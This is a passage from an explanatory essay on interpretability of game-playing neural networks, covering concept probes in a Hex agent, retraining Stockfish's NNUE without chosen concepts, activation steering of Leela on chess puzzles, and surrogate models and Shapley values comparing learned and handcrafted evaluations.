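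The Hex network learned the board's layout alongside the concepts rather than before them. It starts with no information about which cells touch, so Lovering and colleagues tested whether it had learned this by comparing the numbers its first layer assigns to each cell. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with numbers most similar to a given cell's were almost exactly its neighbours on the board. This match began to improve about halfway through training, only after the first gains on the behavioural tests.

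### Are dead cells "decodable but unused"?

The test for dead and captured cells is whether the agent leaves the cell empty while it plays both sides of the game to the end. The trained agent failed about a quarter of these tests. Probes can predict the patterns to some extent, but calling them "decodable but unused" would overstate the failures, since the agent passed about three quarters of the tests.

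The summary is only partly right. Dead and captured cells were also the hardest concepts to decode, so the agent may sometimes fill a dead cell because the network has not recognized it. The agent also improved on these tests during training, which suggests it came to use something related to the concept.

The tests for dead and captured cells are also more demanding, because the agent fails if either side plays in the cell at any point in the rest of the game. If 30 moves remain and each has a 1% chance of filling the cell, the agent fails 26% of the time. The tests are less informative, though, because some of these failures may come after the game is decided. At that point the winner can fill the cell and still win, and the loser has no better move.

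AlphaZero's search rule shows why a small difference in value may not prevent a wasted move. With c = 1 and 64 visits to the position, a move with a probability of 0.05 and 3 visits gets a bonus of 0.05 × 8 / 4 = 0.1. If the useful moves and the pointless one differ in value by only 0.01, the bonus can outweigh the difference.

Some of these moves may be correct. Lovering and colleagues took some of their patterns from Seymour's strategy guide *Hex*, which advises players never to fill an empty dead cell but makes an exception for captured cells. If the losing player refuses to concede, the winner may have to fill captured cells to complete the chain. An agent that plays both sides to the end never concedes, so a strict test can count a necessary move as a failure.

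In the tests for connecting patterns, a mistake loses the game, but in the tests for dead and captured cells, a mistake often doesn't change the result. This difference could account for much of the contrast between concepts the agent "uses" and concepts it does not. A fairer test would use positions in which the player to move is winning but would lose by wasting a turn, and compare the probability the policy network gives to the dead cell with the probability it gives to other losing moves. If the network avoids the dead cell no more than the others, it is probably not using the concept to choose moves.

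### What would establish the claim

Lovering and colleagues state that they ran no counterfactual study, so they did not show that failing to recognize a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board.

An easy first check would be whether the probe and the agent tend to fail on the same boards. Suppose the probe detects the dead cell on 80 of 100 boards, and the agent mistakenly fills it on 25. If the agent's failures are unrelated to the probe's, about 20 of the 25 should occur on the 80 boards where the probe succeeds. If 15 occur on the other 20 boards instead, the agent fails on 75% of the boards where the probe misses the dead cell and 12.5% of those where it detects it. That gap would be evidence against the concept being unused, although some boards might be hard for both the probe and the agent.

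A causal test like Harding's would remove the dead-cell signal from the activations and check whether the agent then plays in dead cells more often. The same test should be run on bridges. If removing the bridge signal disrupts the agent's replies to attacks on bridges, but removing the dead-cell signal has no effect even in positions where a wasted move loses, it is reasonable to call the dead-cell signal "decodable but unused". Without the bridge comparison, a lack of effect might only mean that the researcher changed the wrong part of the activations.

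Nobody appears to have published such a test on a Hex agent. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later work. It describes a network trained for 19×19 Hex that combines AlphaZero's type of block with transformer blocks, whose attention maps show how strongly each cell draws on the others. One map highlighted the stones that Black needed for a winning chain but not Black's other stones. Another highlighted cells that guarantee a connection, as in a bridge. These are selected examples from individual parts of the network, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention changed the moves.

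Hex already has networks suitable for probing. KataHex, a specialized program for larger boards, won every game against all the general-purpose players tested on a 13×13 board in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).

Causal work with rule-based labels has gone further in other games. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier experiments on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Linear probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the network's behaviour. In Go, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* replaces activations along selected paths through the network Leela Zero to investigate how it reads ladders.

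The Othello result does not settle the question for dead cells in Hex. Predicting a legal Othello move requires information about which squares are occupied and by whom, but a Hex agent can win without ever recognizing a dead cell, provided it finds a good move elsewhere.

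## Whether a decodable concept matters to play

Lovering and colleagues built Hex boards on which an agent that ignored a pattern would lose. In ordinary games a concept may rarely come up, and a good search may make up for not knowing it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) therefore measured how much a concept matters over thousands of complete chess games. They trained versions of Stockfish's NNUE that never saw positions with a particular concept and had them play the regular network. They compared the loss of playing strength with how well probes could decode the concept.

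The method comes from language-model research. Pálsson and Björnsson cite Ravichander and colleagues, who removed a concept from a model's training data and found that probes could still predict some of its properties. They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who coined the term "amnesic probing" for deleting a concept from a trained model's activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. Amnesic probing deletes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers recovered some of the deleted information. Pálsson and Björnsson call their method "amnesic-like" because they remove the concept before training.

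### Training Stockfish without a concept

The six concepts are simple facts about which pieces are on the board, so their labels don't have the errors of an engine's evaluation terms. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided concepts so common that removing them would discard much of the training data, and the largest removal was less than 14% of it. They also avoided concepts that never go away once they appear, because removing those would discard every endgame that follows.

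The experiments used Stockfish 15.1 and training positions generated by Leela. Pálsson (2024) explains in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* that the Stockfish developers' training program could already skip chosen positions, so he only had to add code to recognize the six concepts. Whenever the program skipped a position, it drew another, so all the networks trained on batches of the same size. Each network took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card.

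Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

| Concept removed from training | Definition | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
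| Knight pair | Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on squares of opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson invented the dark-square concept as one that shouldn't matter, and its Elo loss is indistinguishable from zero. The losses for the rook pair and the knight pair are also too close to each other to distinguish. But the loss for the bishop pair is 11.7 Elo points larger than for the knight pair, about twice the margin of error for that difference. Chess writers have long considered two bishops worth more together than two knights.

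Elo losses depend on how often a concept comes up and how much it matters when it does. Suppose opposite-coloured bishops appear in one game in ten, and a network that misjudges them scores 40% in those games instead of 50%. Its overall score falls to 49%, a loss of only about 7 Elo points.

The margins in the table reflect chance in the games but not in training. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights would probably differ slightly in strength. With one retrained network per concept, a gap of a few Elo points could come from the starting weights alone.

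### Probe accuracy as a guide to importance

Pálsson and Björnsson probed the network after its second layer, using a million positions from games played on Lichess. They compared a linear probe, a small neural network and a probe made of decision trees.

The queen advantage was both the easiest concept to decode and the most important, and the dark-square pawns ranked last on both measures. But the bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly identical probe accuracy, although losing the bishop pair hurt play twice as much. Their accuracy was probably similar because both labels depend only on piece counts. The network needs the numbers of bishops and knights for almost everything it evaluates, so its activations would carry those counts even if having a pair made no difference.

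The table below shows how closely different versions of the probe score correlated with Elo loss across the six concepts.

| Probe score | Linear probe | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| The same, minus accuracy on an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The same, minus accuracy on the network retrained without the concept | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

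Six concepts are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.58 for six concepts. A correlation of 0.73 gives a z of 0.93. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.97. For 0.92, the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.99. The raw accuracies are therefore compatible with no relation to importance at all. The drop in accuracy after retraining very probably does have a relation to it, but the two intervals overlap so much that the correlations alone can't establish which measure is better.

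Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the results for the other five. With the neural-network probe, predictions from raw accuracy had an average error of 8.8 Elo points, and predictions from the drop after retraining had an average error of 3.7. Guessing the average loss of the other five concepts, without using a probe, would give an average error of 10.2. Raw accuracy therefore reduces this error only slightly, while the drop after retraining reduces it by almost two-thirds.

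Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help. With the linear probe, the average error was 10.5, slightly worse than guessing the average. A concept that doesn't matter to play can still become easier to decode during training if the network needs the same information for something else.

The drop in accuracy after retraining could be a better guide because a network develops features for a concept only if they improve its evaluations. A network retrained without the relevant positions would not develop those features, so accuracy should fall only for concepts that mattered. The results fit this account, since accuracy fell clearly for the queen advantage and the bishop pair but stayed about the same for the less important concepts.

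A less interesting explanation for the correlation is that the Elo loss and the drop in accuracy are both measured on the same retrained network. If a training run went badly, the network might play worse and also be harder to probe, even if the concept had nothing to do with either. Training several networks per concept, and using some for the games and others for the probes, would rule this out.

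The results also depend on the choice of probe. Pálsson and Björnsson showed this with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It compressed the 768 numbers that describe a board into a layer of only 32, then rebuilt the board with 99.7% accuracy. That layer must have carried information about White's queen, because the network rebuilt the queen's position from it. Yet during training, the linear probe became worse at detecting the queen in that layer, while the neural-network probe tracked it more accurately. Stockfish's network also compresses its input heavily, so linear probes may underestimate how well it represents some concepts, but the neural-network probe's advantage in the table is too small to confirm this.

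### What the retrained networks still knew

The network trained without the queen advantage still valued queens highly. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the value it gave to each type of piece, and its queen was worth only about half a pawn less than the regular network's. Its training included many positions with queens on both sides or on neither, and it apparently inferred most of a queen's value from them. An engine with no estimate of a queen's value would lose far more than 31.6 Elo points. The network lost that much because it had to extrapolate when evaluating positions where only one side had a queen.

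Extrapolation can also produce wrong valuations. The network trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight, which may explain some of its 10 lost Elo points. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop. Removing rook-pair advantages hardly changed the value the network gave a second rook, but it lowered Elo by about as much as removing knight-pair advantages did, so some of the Elo loss in the rook case probably has another source.

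One possible source is correlated knowledge. A position in which only one side has two rooks usually has other imbalances, such as a rook against a bishop and a pawn. Deleting those positions also removes what the network could learn from them about these other imbalances. The dark-square result is a rough control, because it suggests that skipping some positions does no harm in itself. A closer control would remove the same number of positions, with similar piece counts and imbalances but without the concept.

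Pálsson and Björnsson recommend retraining where it is possible, but it often takes too much compute. Retraining Stockfish's small network takes twelve hours per concept, which is practical, but training AlphaZero to play chess took thousands of specialised chips. For large networks, researchers have to change the behaviour of an existing network instead.

### Measuring which concepts a layer favours

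*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, does this with the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and after each layer it represents every square of the board with 768 numbers.

The researchers begin by finding out which moves the network would choose if it stopped early. They switch off the contributions of all layers after a given one and pass the activations to the policy head, which turns them into move probabilities. They then ask how those moves would change Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. For a position s, a term c and a layer ℓ, they define the layer's concept preference as

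Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · (c(sₘ) − c(s)),

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and sₘ is the position after that move. The concept preference is therefore the change in the term that Stockfish would record on average if the network picked its moves from that layer. The researchers score every term from the point of view of the side to move, so an increase is always good for that side.

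The following example uses the term for the player's own king safety in a position with three legal moves.

| Move | Change in king safety | Probability at a middle layer | Probability at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | −30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Quiet developing move | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| King retreat | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Concept preference | | −16 | 7 |

The position and Stockfish's scores are the same for both layers, so the 23-point difference comes only from the change in move probabilities.

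The researchers calculated preferences for all 93 Stockfish labels in 10,000 positions from games between computers. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the preferences shifted steadily towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

Concept preference can be measured without a probe, and it is different from decodability. A network that tends to castle would have a preference for king safety even if its activations did not predict Stockfish's king-safety score. A probe could also predict that score perfectly from the activations of a network whose moves leave the score unchanged on average.

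### Solutions the network finds and drops

The shift towards safety could explain the study's "forgotten" puzzles, which the network solves at some middle layer before choosing a different move in its final output. In 98.3% of these puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles.

Probes can still read a later move of the solution in most of these puzzles, so the network has decodable information about a winning line that it does not play. The researchers tested whether the network uses this information in puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the solution was still the top choice one layer before the end. They cut the single connection that carries information from the square where the player's next move lands to the square where the first move lands. The solution stopped being the top choice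 in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network. In those puzzles, the network used information about the future to find the right move, but its final output favored a different one.

To test whether a preference for safety causes this, the researchers steered the network, meaning that they added a fixed set of numbers to its activations. They first calculated the gradient of the final concept preference, which tells how much the preference would change if each of the 768 numbers increased slightly. They averaged this gradient over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares, then scaled the result to a length of 1, which gives a direction v. The steered activations are

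h′ = h + α · L · v,

where L is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. The same 768 numbers go to every square in every position.

They tested this on 10,000 puzzles, of which the unsteered network solves 88.6%. To avoid picking a strength that happened to suit the test puzzles, they chose it on a random half of them and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this 200 times. Reducing the weight on opponent threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the solve rate to 92.4%. With α = −0.5, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

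As a baseline, the researchers steered with 50 random directions, choosing the strengths the same way. The terms for the player's own threats, the opponent's threats and the opponent's king safety did substantially better than the average random direction at every layer. The player's own king safety, the term closest to the usual idea of playing safe, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

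Random directions are a weak baseline because, in a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction that the network uses, with a typical cosine similarity of only 0.04. The other Stockfish terms are a stronger baseline, since their directions also come from gradients. They outperform the random directions too, but by a smaller margin and less consistently. When the procedure searched all terms, layers and strengths, it selected a safety-related term in all 200 repetitions, and opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of them.

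The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it. The unsteered network gets all of these puzzles wrong, so steering could not reduce the number solved. The random directions are a baseline for the 10,000 general puzzles, and the matching baseline for the 71.7% would be the share of the forgotten puzzles that random pushes recover. Some random pushes would probably recover a few, because the network still gives the solution a median probability of 16%.

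Steering also solved some puzzles that no layer had solved. In the general set, it solved 34.4% of these, along with 62.4% of the puzzles the network had forgotten. Together with the 519 additional solutions, these rates imply that the network had forgotten about 450 puzzles and never solved about 700, so roughly 240 of the 519 would come from the never-solved group. A general push towards aggression would help with both groups, since puzzles usually reward forcing moves. The result is good evidence that caution in the late layers makes the network lose many solutions, but it doesn't show that caution is the only reason it loses them.

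Another experiment supports the researchers' account more directly. They steered the network at layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king, and tracked the solution's probability from layer to layer. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, this probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain appeared in the last layer. Steering therefore seems to have weakened the network's final decision against the solution more than it strengthened the search for it.

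### Puzzles and games

A network that solves more puzzles does not necessarily play better. Most positions have no winning sacrifice, and a network that gives less weight to the opponent's threats may play worse in them. The last layer is clearly useful. When the researchers took moves from one layer earlier, the network found 43.7% of the forgotten solutions but only 76.7% of those that the full network finds. A tournament between the steered and unsteered networks, like the one Pálsson and Björnsson ran, would measure steering's overall effect in Elo points.

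The forgotten puzzles also matter much less once Leela searches. It solves 53.7% of the puzzles when it can search 8 positions and 99.1% when it can search 2,048. The search used in training would have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up. The researchers conclude that the network learned to play cautiously in ordinary positions, where caution is sensible, and does the same in exceptional ones.

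### A useful handle on behaviour

The steering direction is calculated from the gradient of the network's behaviour, without a probe. Such a gradient exists for almost any way of scoring moves. A researcher could define a term for how close the pieces are to the left edge of the board, calculate its gradient, and probably make Leela move its pieces to the left, but this would not show that Leela had a concept of leftness.

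An engine term can work in the same way. Suppose a network has to choose between a capture and a quiet move, and its only relevant activation, a, measures how much it likes captures. It plays the capture with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Stockfish's term for opponent threats falls by 30 after the capture and rises by 10 after the quiet move, so the concept preference is

−30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 40p.

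When a is 0, p is 0.5 and the preference is −10. Raising a to 1 increases p to 0.73 and lowers the preference to −19. The gradient therefore identifies a as the number to change to reduce concern about threats. Changing it works, even though the network in this example represents only a bias toward captures.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests for this problem by measuring how well changes in each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 for two measures of success. But the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the opponent's king safety steered better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The player's own king safety steered only slightly better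 than predicted. Move types therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it for most of the safety-related terms.

Even so, the network need not contain a number that corresponds to Stockfish's threats term. Steering adds the same vector to every square, so it can't indicate which piece is in danger. Its effect is more like a change in general caution. At α = −0.5, the added vector is also half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a large change, while a gradient is reliable only for small ones. Stockfish's term helps the researchers find this vector even if the network computes threats with a completely different formula.

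A probe could help determine what the dial does. A researcher could train one to predict the opponent-threats term from the layer after the steering point, then compare its readings with and without steering. If the readings fell along with the caution, the steered network would probably be detecting fewer threats. If they stayed the same while the moves changed, it would still be detecting the threats but giving them less weight. The researcher would have to allow for the numbers that steering adds, which can shift the probe's reading by the same amount in every position, so a change in how well the readings track the real threats across positions would be more informative than a change in their average.

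## A sum of terms against a learned value

Before the final corrections in Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, 30 extra points of middlegame mobility add 30 points to the middlegame total, whatever the other terms are worth. If the programmers wanted the value of one feature to depend on another, they had to write both into the same term, as they did for attackers near a king. A neural network doesn't have this restriction, so it can value a knight highly next to an exposed king and much less when the knight is stuck behind its own pawns.

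Researchers compare the two designs with a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the network's output. The usual surrogate is a weighted sum of concepts. Its weights are easy to read, but if the network's output depends on combinations of features, each weight is only an average of a concept's effect across many situations.

### An attack that needs two pieces

Suppose a network values an attack on the king at 20 points if only a queen or only a knight takes part, and at 100 points if both do. The table compares these values with the best-fitting sum when the four cases (neither piece, queen only, knight only, and both) are equally common.

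| Attackers | Network's value | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −15 |
| Queen only | 20 | 35 |
| Knight only | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 100 | 85 |

In the network, the first attacker to arrive adds 20 points and the second adds 80. A sum that gives each attacker 50 points has an r² of 0.85, so it looks like a good description of the network even though no attacker is ever worth 50 points.

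The weight also depends on the sample. If five of every ten positions have no attackers, two have only the queen, two have only the knight and one has both, the best weight for each attacker falls to 39, even though the network hasn't changed. A third feature worth 60 points when both pieces attack would make the sum exact for any sample, but the researcher has to think of including it.

### A weighted sum for AlphaZero

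McGrath and colleagues fitted surrogates to AlphaZero's value head at many checkpoints. Their model predicts the value as

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where c is the list of concept values, w their weights and b a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, like the value head's own output. It also makes an advantage count for less when a side is already winning. Adding 0.5 inside the function raises the value from 0 to 0.46 in a level position, but only from 0.76 to 0.91 if the sum was already 1.

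The weights minimize the average absolute error (the L1 loss) on 100,000 positions. With squared error, the piece weights came out systematically too low. Positions in the middle of an exchange might be one reason. If an extra knight is worth 3 in nine positions out of ten and 0 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to recapture, the best single value is 2.7 for squared error and 3 for absolute error.

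The first surrogate used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, on positions where at least one of these numbers differed. Its weights, relative to that of a pawn, approached textbook values after about 128,000 training steps.

The second regression used six Stockfish 8 terms. The weight on material began to rise at about 16,000 training steps, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility rose from 32,000 steps on. The weight on space rose late and stayed low, while imbalance received a small negative weight. This order fits Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero learned material first and king safety later.

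A surrogate adds to the probe results by relating concepts to the network's output. But the evidence is still correlational, so a term can receive weight because it correlates with something else that the value head uses.

The weights for the six terms also depend on how much each term varies, because McGrath and colleagues divided every term by its standard deviation. This puts the terms on a common scale. But in a sample where material varied twice as much, its weight would double even if AlphaZero valued an extra pawn the same as before.

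### Why correlated terms make weights unstable

If two terms usually rise and fall together, the data say little about which of them deserves the weight. For two terms scaled to a variance of 1, the least-squares weight of the first is

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two terms with the network's value, and ρ is the correlation between the terms. The formula for w₂ swaps r₁ and r₂. These are the weights when ρ is 0.9:

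| r₁ | r₂ | w₁ | w₂ | r² of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.38 |

The sum predicts about equally well in each row, but the weights are very different. In the last row, the second term has a negative weight even though it correlates positively with the value. The formula is exact only for least squares, but a fit with tanh and absolute error has the same problem.

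AlphaZero's small negative weight for imbalance may come from the overlap between imbalance and material, since both depend on which pieces are on the board. The weight is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero assigns lower value to the piece combinations that Stockfish scores highly. McGrath and colleagues draw the safer conclusion that imbalance contributes negligibly to the prediction.

In the *PNAS* version, McGrath and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals based on three training runs with three samples each. The intervals show how much the weights vary by chance, but they would not reveal a distortion that recurs in every run, such as material being given weight that should go to a correlated term.

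### Stockfish's network against its handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish 14.1 had both a handcrafted evaluation and NNUE, so researchers could score the same position with each and compare the results. Pálsson and Björnsson did this in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, using 100,000 positions drawn at random from a Leela data set.

NNUE is partly a sum. One path from its inputs to its output is a single linear layer, which works like a table of values for each piece on each square. Another path goes through several nonlinear layers, and the network has eight versions of these layers for different numbers of pieces on the board.

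Pálsson and Björnsson first fitted both evaluations with piece counts alone. The fitted piece values were close to the textbook ones, but slightly higher for the handcrafted evaluation, especially for the queen, and slightly lower for NNUE. In both, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game went on, so a single weight per piece averages over phases of the game.

They then fitted each evaluation with the thirteen handcrafted terms, including "winnable", which corrects for advantages that are hard to convert into a win. The fit had an r² of 0.999 for the handcrafted evaluation, which confirms that the method can recover a sum when the evaluation is one. For NNUE, r² was only 0.497.

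### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Pálsson and Björnsson measured each term's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When terms are added to the surrogate one at a time, the increase in r² from each term depends on which terms are already included. A term's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. The researchers estimated it from a sample of orders, since thirteen terms have more than six billion.

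For example, two terms might reach an r² of 0.50 and 0.30 alone and 0.60 together. The first term adds 0.50 if it is entered first and 0.30 if it is entered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The second term adds 0.30 if entered first and 0.10 if entered second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.60, the r² of the full model. Shapley values always sum to the full model's r², because the increases in any order do.

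| Term | NNUE | Handcrafted | Share of the NNUE column | Share of the handcrafted column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55% | 57% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25% | 15% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7% | 5% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5% | 8% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3% | 4% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 3% | 9% |
| Seven other terms | 0.013 | 0.038 | 2% | 4% |
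| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 | | |

A term can have a large Shapley value even if the evaluation doesn't use it. Suppose an evaluation equals term A exactly, and term B has a correlation of 0.8 with A. B gets a weight of zero in the full fit. But B alone has an r² of 0.64, so it adds 0.64 to r² when it enters the fit before A and nothing when it enters after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.32, which is nearly a third of the total r².

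Winnable has a smaller fitted weight for NNUE than for the handcrafted evaluation, but a higher Shapley value. Part of the reason may be that Stockfish calculates winnable from the rest of the evaluation and gives it a sign that depends on which side is ahead. The term can therefore predict any sensible evaluation to some extent, even if NNUE calculates nothing like it.

### Two totals that should match

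The Shapley values for NNUE should sum to the r² of the fit, but they sum to 0.749 and the r² is 0.497. Rounding thirteen numbers to three decimals could change the sum by at most 0.007. Sampling is also an unlikely cause, because the increases in r² from adding the terms one at a time sum to the full r² in any order. The values in the handcrafted column sum correctly to the r² of their fit.

The published paper contains both numbers. Its text says the terms explain less than 50% of NNUE's variation, and the caption of the figure with the fitted weights gives 0.497. Pálsson reprints the paper in his thesis with the same numbers and says in a summary that the terms explain about 50%. Neither document explains the difference, so the two results probably come from fits that differed, perhaps in the positions they included or how they treated extreme scores. Rerunning the published code might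 settle which number is right.

Until then, the fitted sum does not account for a quarter to a half of NNUE's variation. Comparing terms by their shares of each column is somewhat safer, because the NNUE shares would still be correct if the error inflated all the NNUE values by the same proportion.

On that basis, material accounts for nearly the same share of what the terms explain in both evaluations, 55% and 57%. The Shapley values therefore give little support to the claim that NNUE puts less weight on material than the handcrafted evaluation does, although the piece values are consistent with it. The difference is much larger for king safety, whose share for NNUE is less than a third of its share for the handcrafted evaluation.

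### King safety and the disputed positions

Pálsson and Björnsson also looked at NNUE's activations and at individual positions, and both bear on why king safety counts for so little.

Linear probes predicted every term tested better from the network's first hidden layer than from its input. Between the input and the hidden layer, r² more than quadrupled for winnable but hardly changed for space. Even in the hidden layer, king safety and threats had the lowest scores.

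As with AlphaZero, a probe can do better on a later layer than on the input even if the network has computed nothing new. NNUE's input has a separate number for each combination of king square, piece and piece square. Most of these combinations are rare, so a probe trained on 100,000 positions has little data on many of them. A probe on the first layer could do better just because that layer pools them.

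Pálsson and Björnsson selected positions where NNUE and the handcrafted evaluation gave a clear advantage to opposite sides, then inspected some by hand. In one, White is three points behind in material but can move a knight to f6, checking the king and attacking a rook. NNUE gives the advantage to White, while the handcrafted evaluation gives it to Black. In another, both sides are racing to promote a pawn, and NNUE correctly gives the advantage to Black, whose new queen will arrive with check.

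In two more positions, which concern king safety directly, the handcrafted evaluation favours the attacker, mainly because of its king-safety term, while NNUE slightly, and correctly, favours the defender. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handcrafted term often overestimates the danger when a rook or queen can attack the king immediately. The two positions are their main evidence for the view that NNUE has its own, better measure of king safety.

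This reading is plausible, but a few selected positions cannot show how often NNUE is right. The fork and the pawn race are also unfair tests of the handcrafted evaluation, which relies on search to find such tactics. A better test would be to take all the quiet positions where the two evaluations disagree mainly because of king safety, and count how often a deep search agrees with each one.

Tactics may also explain part of the low r². Pálsson and Björnsson sampled positions at random and do not mention removing those with captures or forks pending. If NNUE's evaluation accounts for the result of these tactics and the terms do not, the sum of the terms will not match it. If r² is higher on quiet positions alone, the increase would show how much of the gap comes from tactics.

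### What one piece is worth in one position

Other researchers have dropped the engine's terms and tried to value each piece directly. *On the Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) gives a value to every combination of colour, piece and square. These values can reflect that a knight is usually better in the centre, but a knight on f5 gets the same value in every position.

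Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured how much a piece's value depends on the rest of the board. They defined that value as the engine's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation of the same position without that piece. Using Stockfish 17, they calculated about 12 million such values from grandmaster games, then trained small networks to predict them. Some networks were given only the piece's type, colour and square, while others were also given a compressed description of the whole board.

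On games that the networks had not trained on, the average error was 78 centipawns for the network without the board and 65 for the one with it. On a second data set, from Magnus Carlsen's games, the errors were 83 and 73. In one example, which compares black bishops on g7 in two different games, the network without the board values both at 539 centipawns. The network with the board values the bishop blocked by White's pawns at 453 and the one that supports an attack at 950.

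Context probably matters more than the 16% reduction in error suggests. The better network had an error of only 53 centipawns on its training games, so it partly memorized them, and its input leaves out whose turn it is. An error of 65 centipawns is still large, since removing a pawn typically changed the evaluation by about 150.

Tang and colleagues' values for a rook and a queen, averaged over all positions, are only 3.8 and 5.1 pawns. They suspect the values are low because recent versions of Stockfish tie their scores to winning chances. A side that has lost a knight is often already losing, so losing a queen instead makes less difference than the textbook values suggest. The tanh in the AlphaZero surrogate allows for this levelling off. Tang and colleagues cite AlphaZero values of 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen from an earlier DeepMind study.

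They also acknowledge that removing one piece at a time ignores interactions. In the attack by the queen and knight, removing either piece lowers the attack's value by 80 points, so the two seem to be worth 160 points in an attack worth only 100. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) avoids this by calculating Shapley values for the pieces in a single position. The method removes many different sets of pieces and averages what each piece adds. In the example, the queen and knight would get 50 points each.

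In one of Spinnato's positions, a black rook hemmed in by pawns gets 0.32 on a scale of winning chances, while White's freer rook gets 0.56. Two evaluations can agree overall but value individual pieces differently. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela both rate White's position as better, but Stockfish values a white rook far above Black's queen, while Leela values the two about equally.

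Spinnato points out that these values average over many boards that could never arise in the game, so they do not show what would happen if the piece disappeared from the actual position. For example, many of the altered boards lack the pawns that trap the rook, so its score of 0.32 probably includes credit for freedom to move that it does not have.

Stockfish's developers have also found combinations of pieces useful. In November 2025 they added inputs to NNUE for pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. They estimated a gain of about 14 Elo points in one test, according to their notes as reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). Stockfish 18 was the first major release with these inputs, and Stockfish 19 removed redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

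The idea partly returns to older practice. According to the review *Chess AI*, the early neural engine NeuroChess received inputs such as the number of weak pawns and the relative position of the knight and queen. The current NNUE still begins by adding up contributions, but some now come from pairs of pieces, so Pálsson and Björnsson's results for version 14.1 may not hold for the current network.

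### What a poor fit implies

A poor fit, like a low probe score, is ambiguous. The network may lack some of the terms, weigh them by context or compute something else. More simply, its output may level off when one side is far ahead. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a straight line without a tanh, so this could explain some of their gap.

A surrogate that can combine the same thirteen terms freely, such as a model made of decision trees, would help to separate these explanations. If r² rose from 0.50 to 0.70 on unseen positions, at least 20% of NNUE's variation would come from nonlinear effects of single terms or from combinations of terms. The remaining 30% would mostly reflect information outside the terms, provided the model had enough data to find the combinations. Pálsson and Björnsson did not report such a fit.

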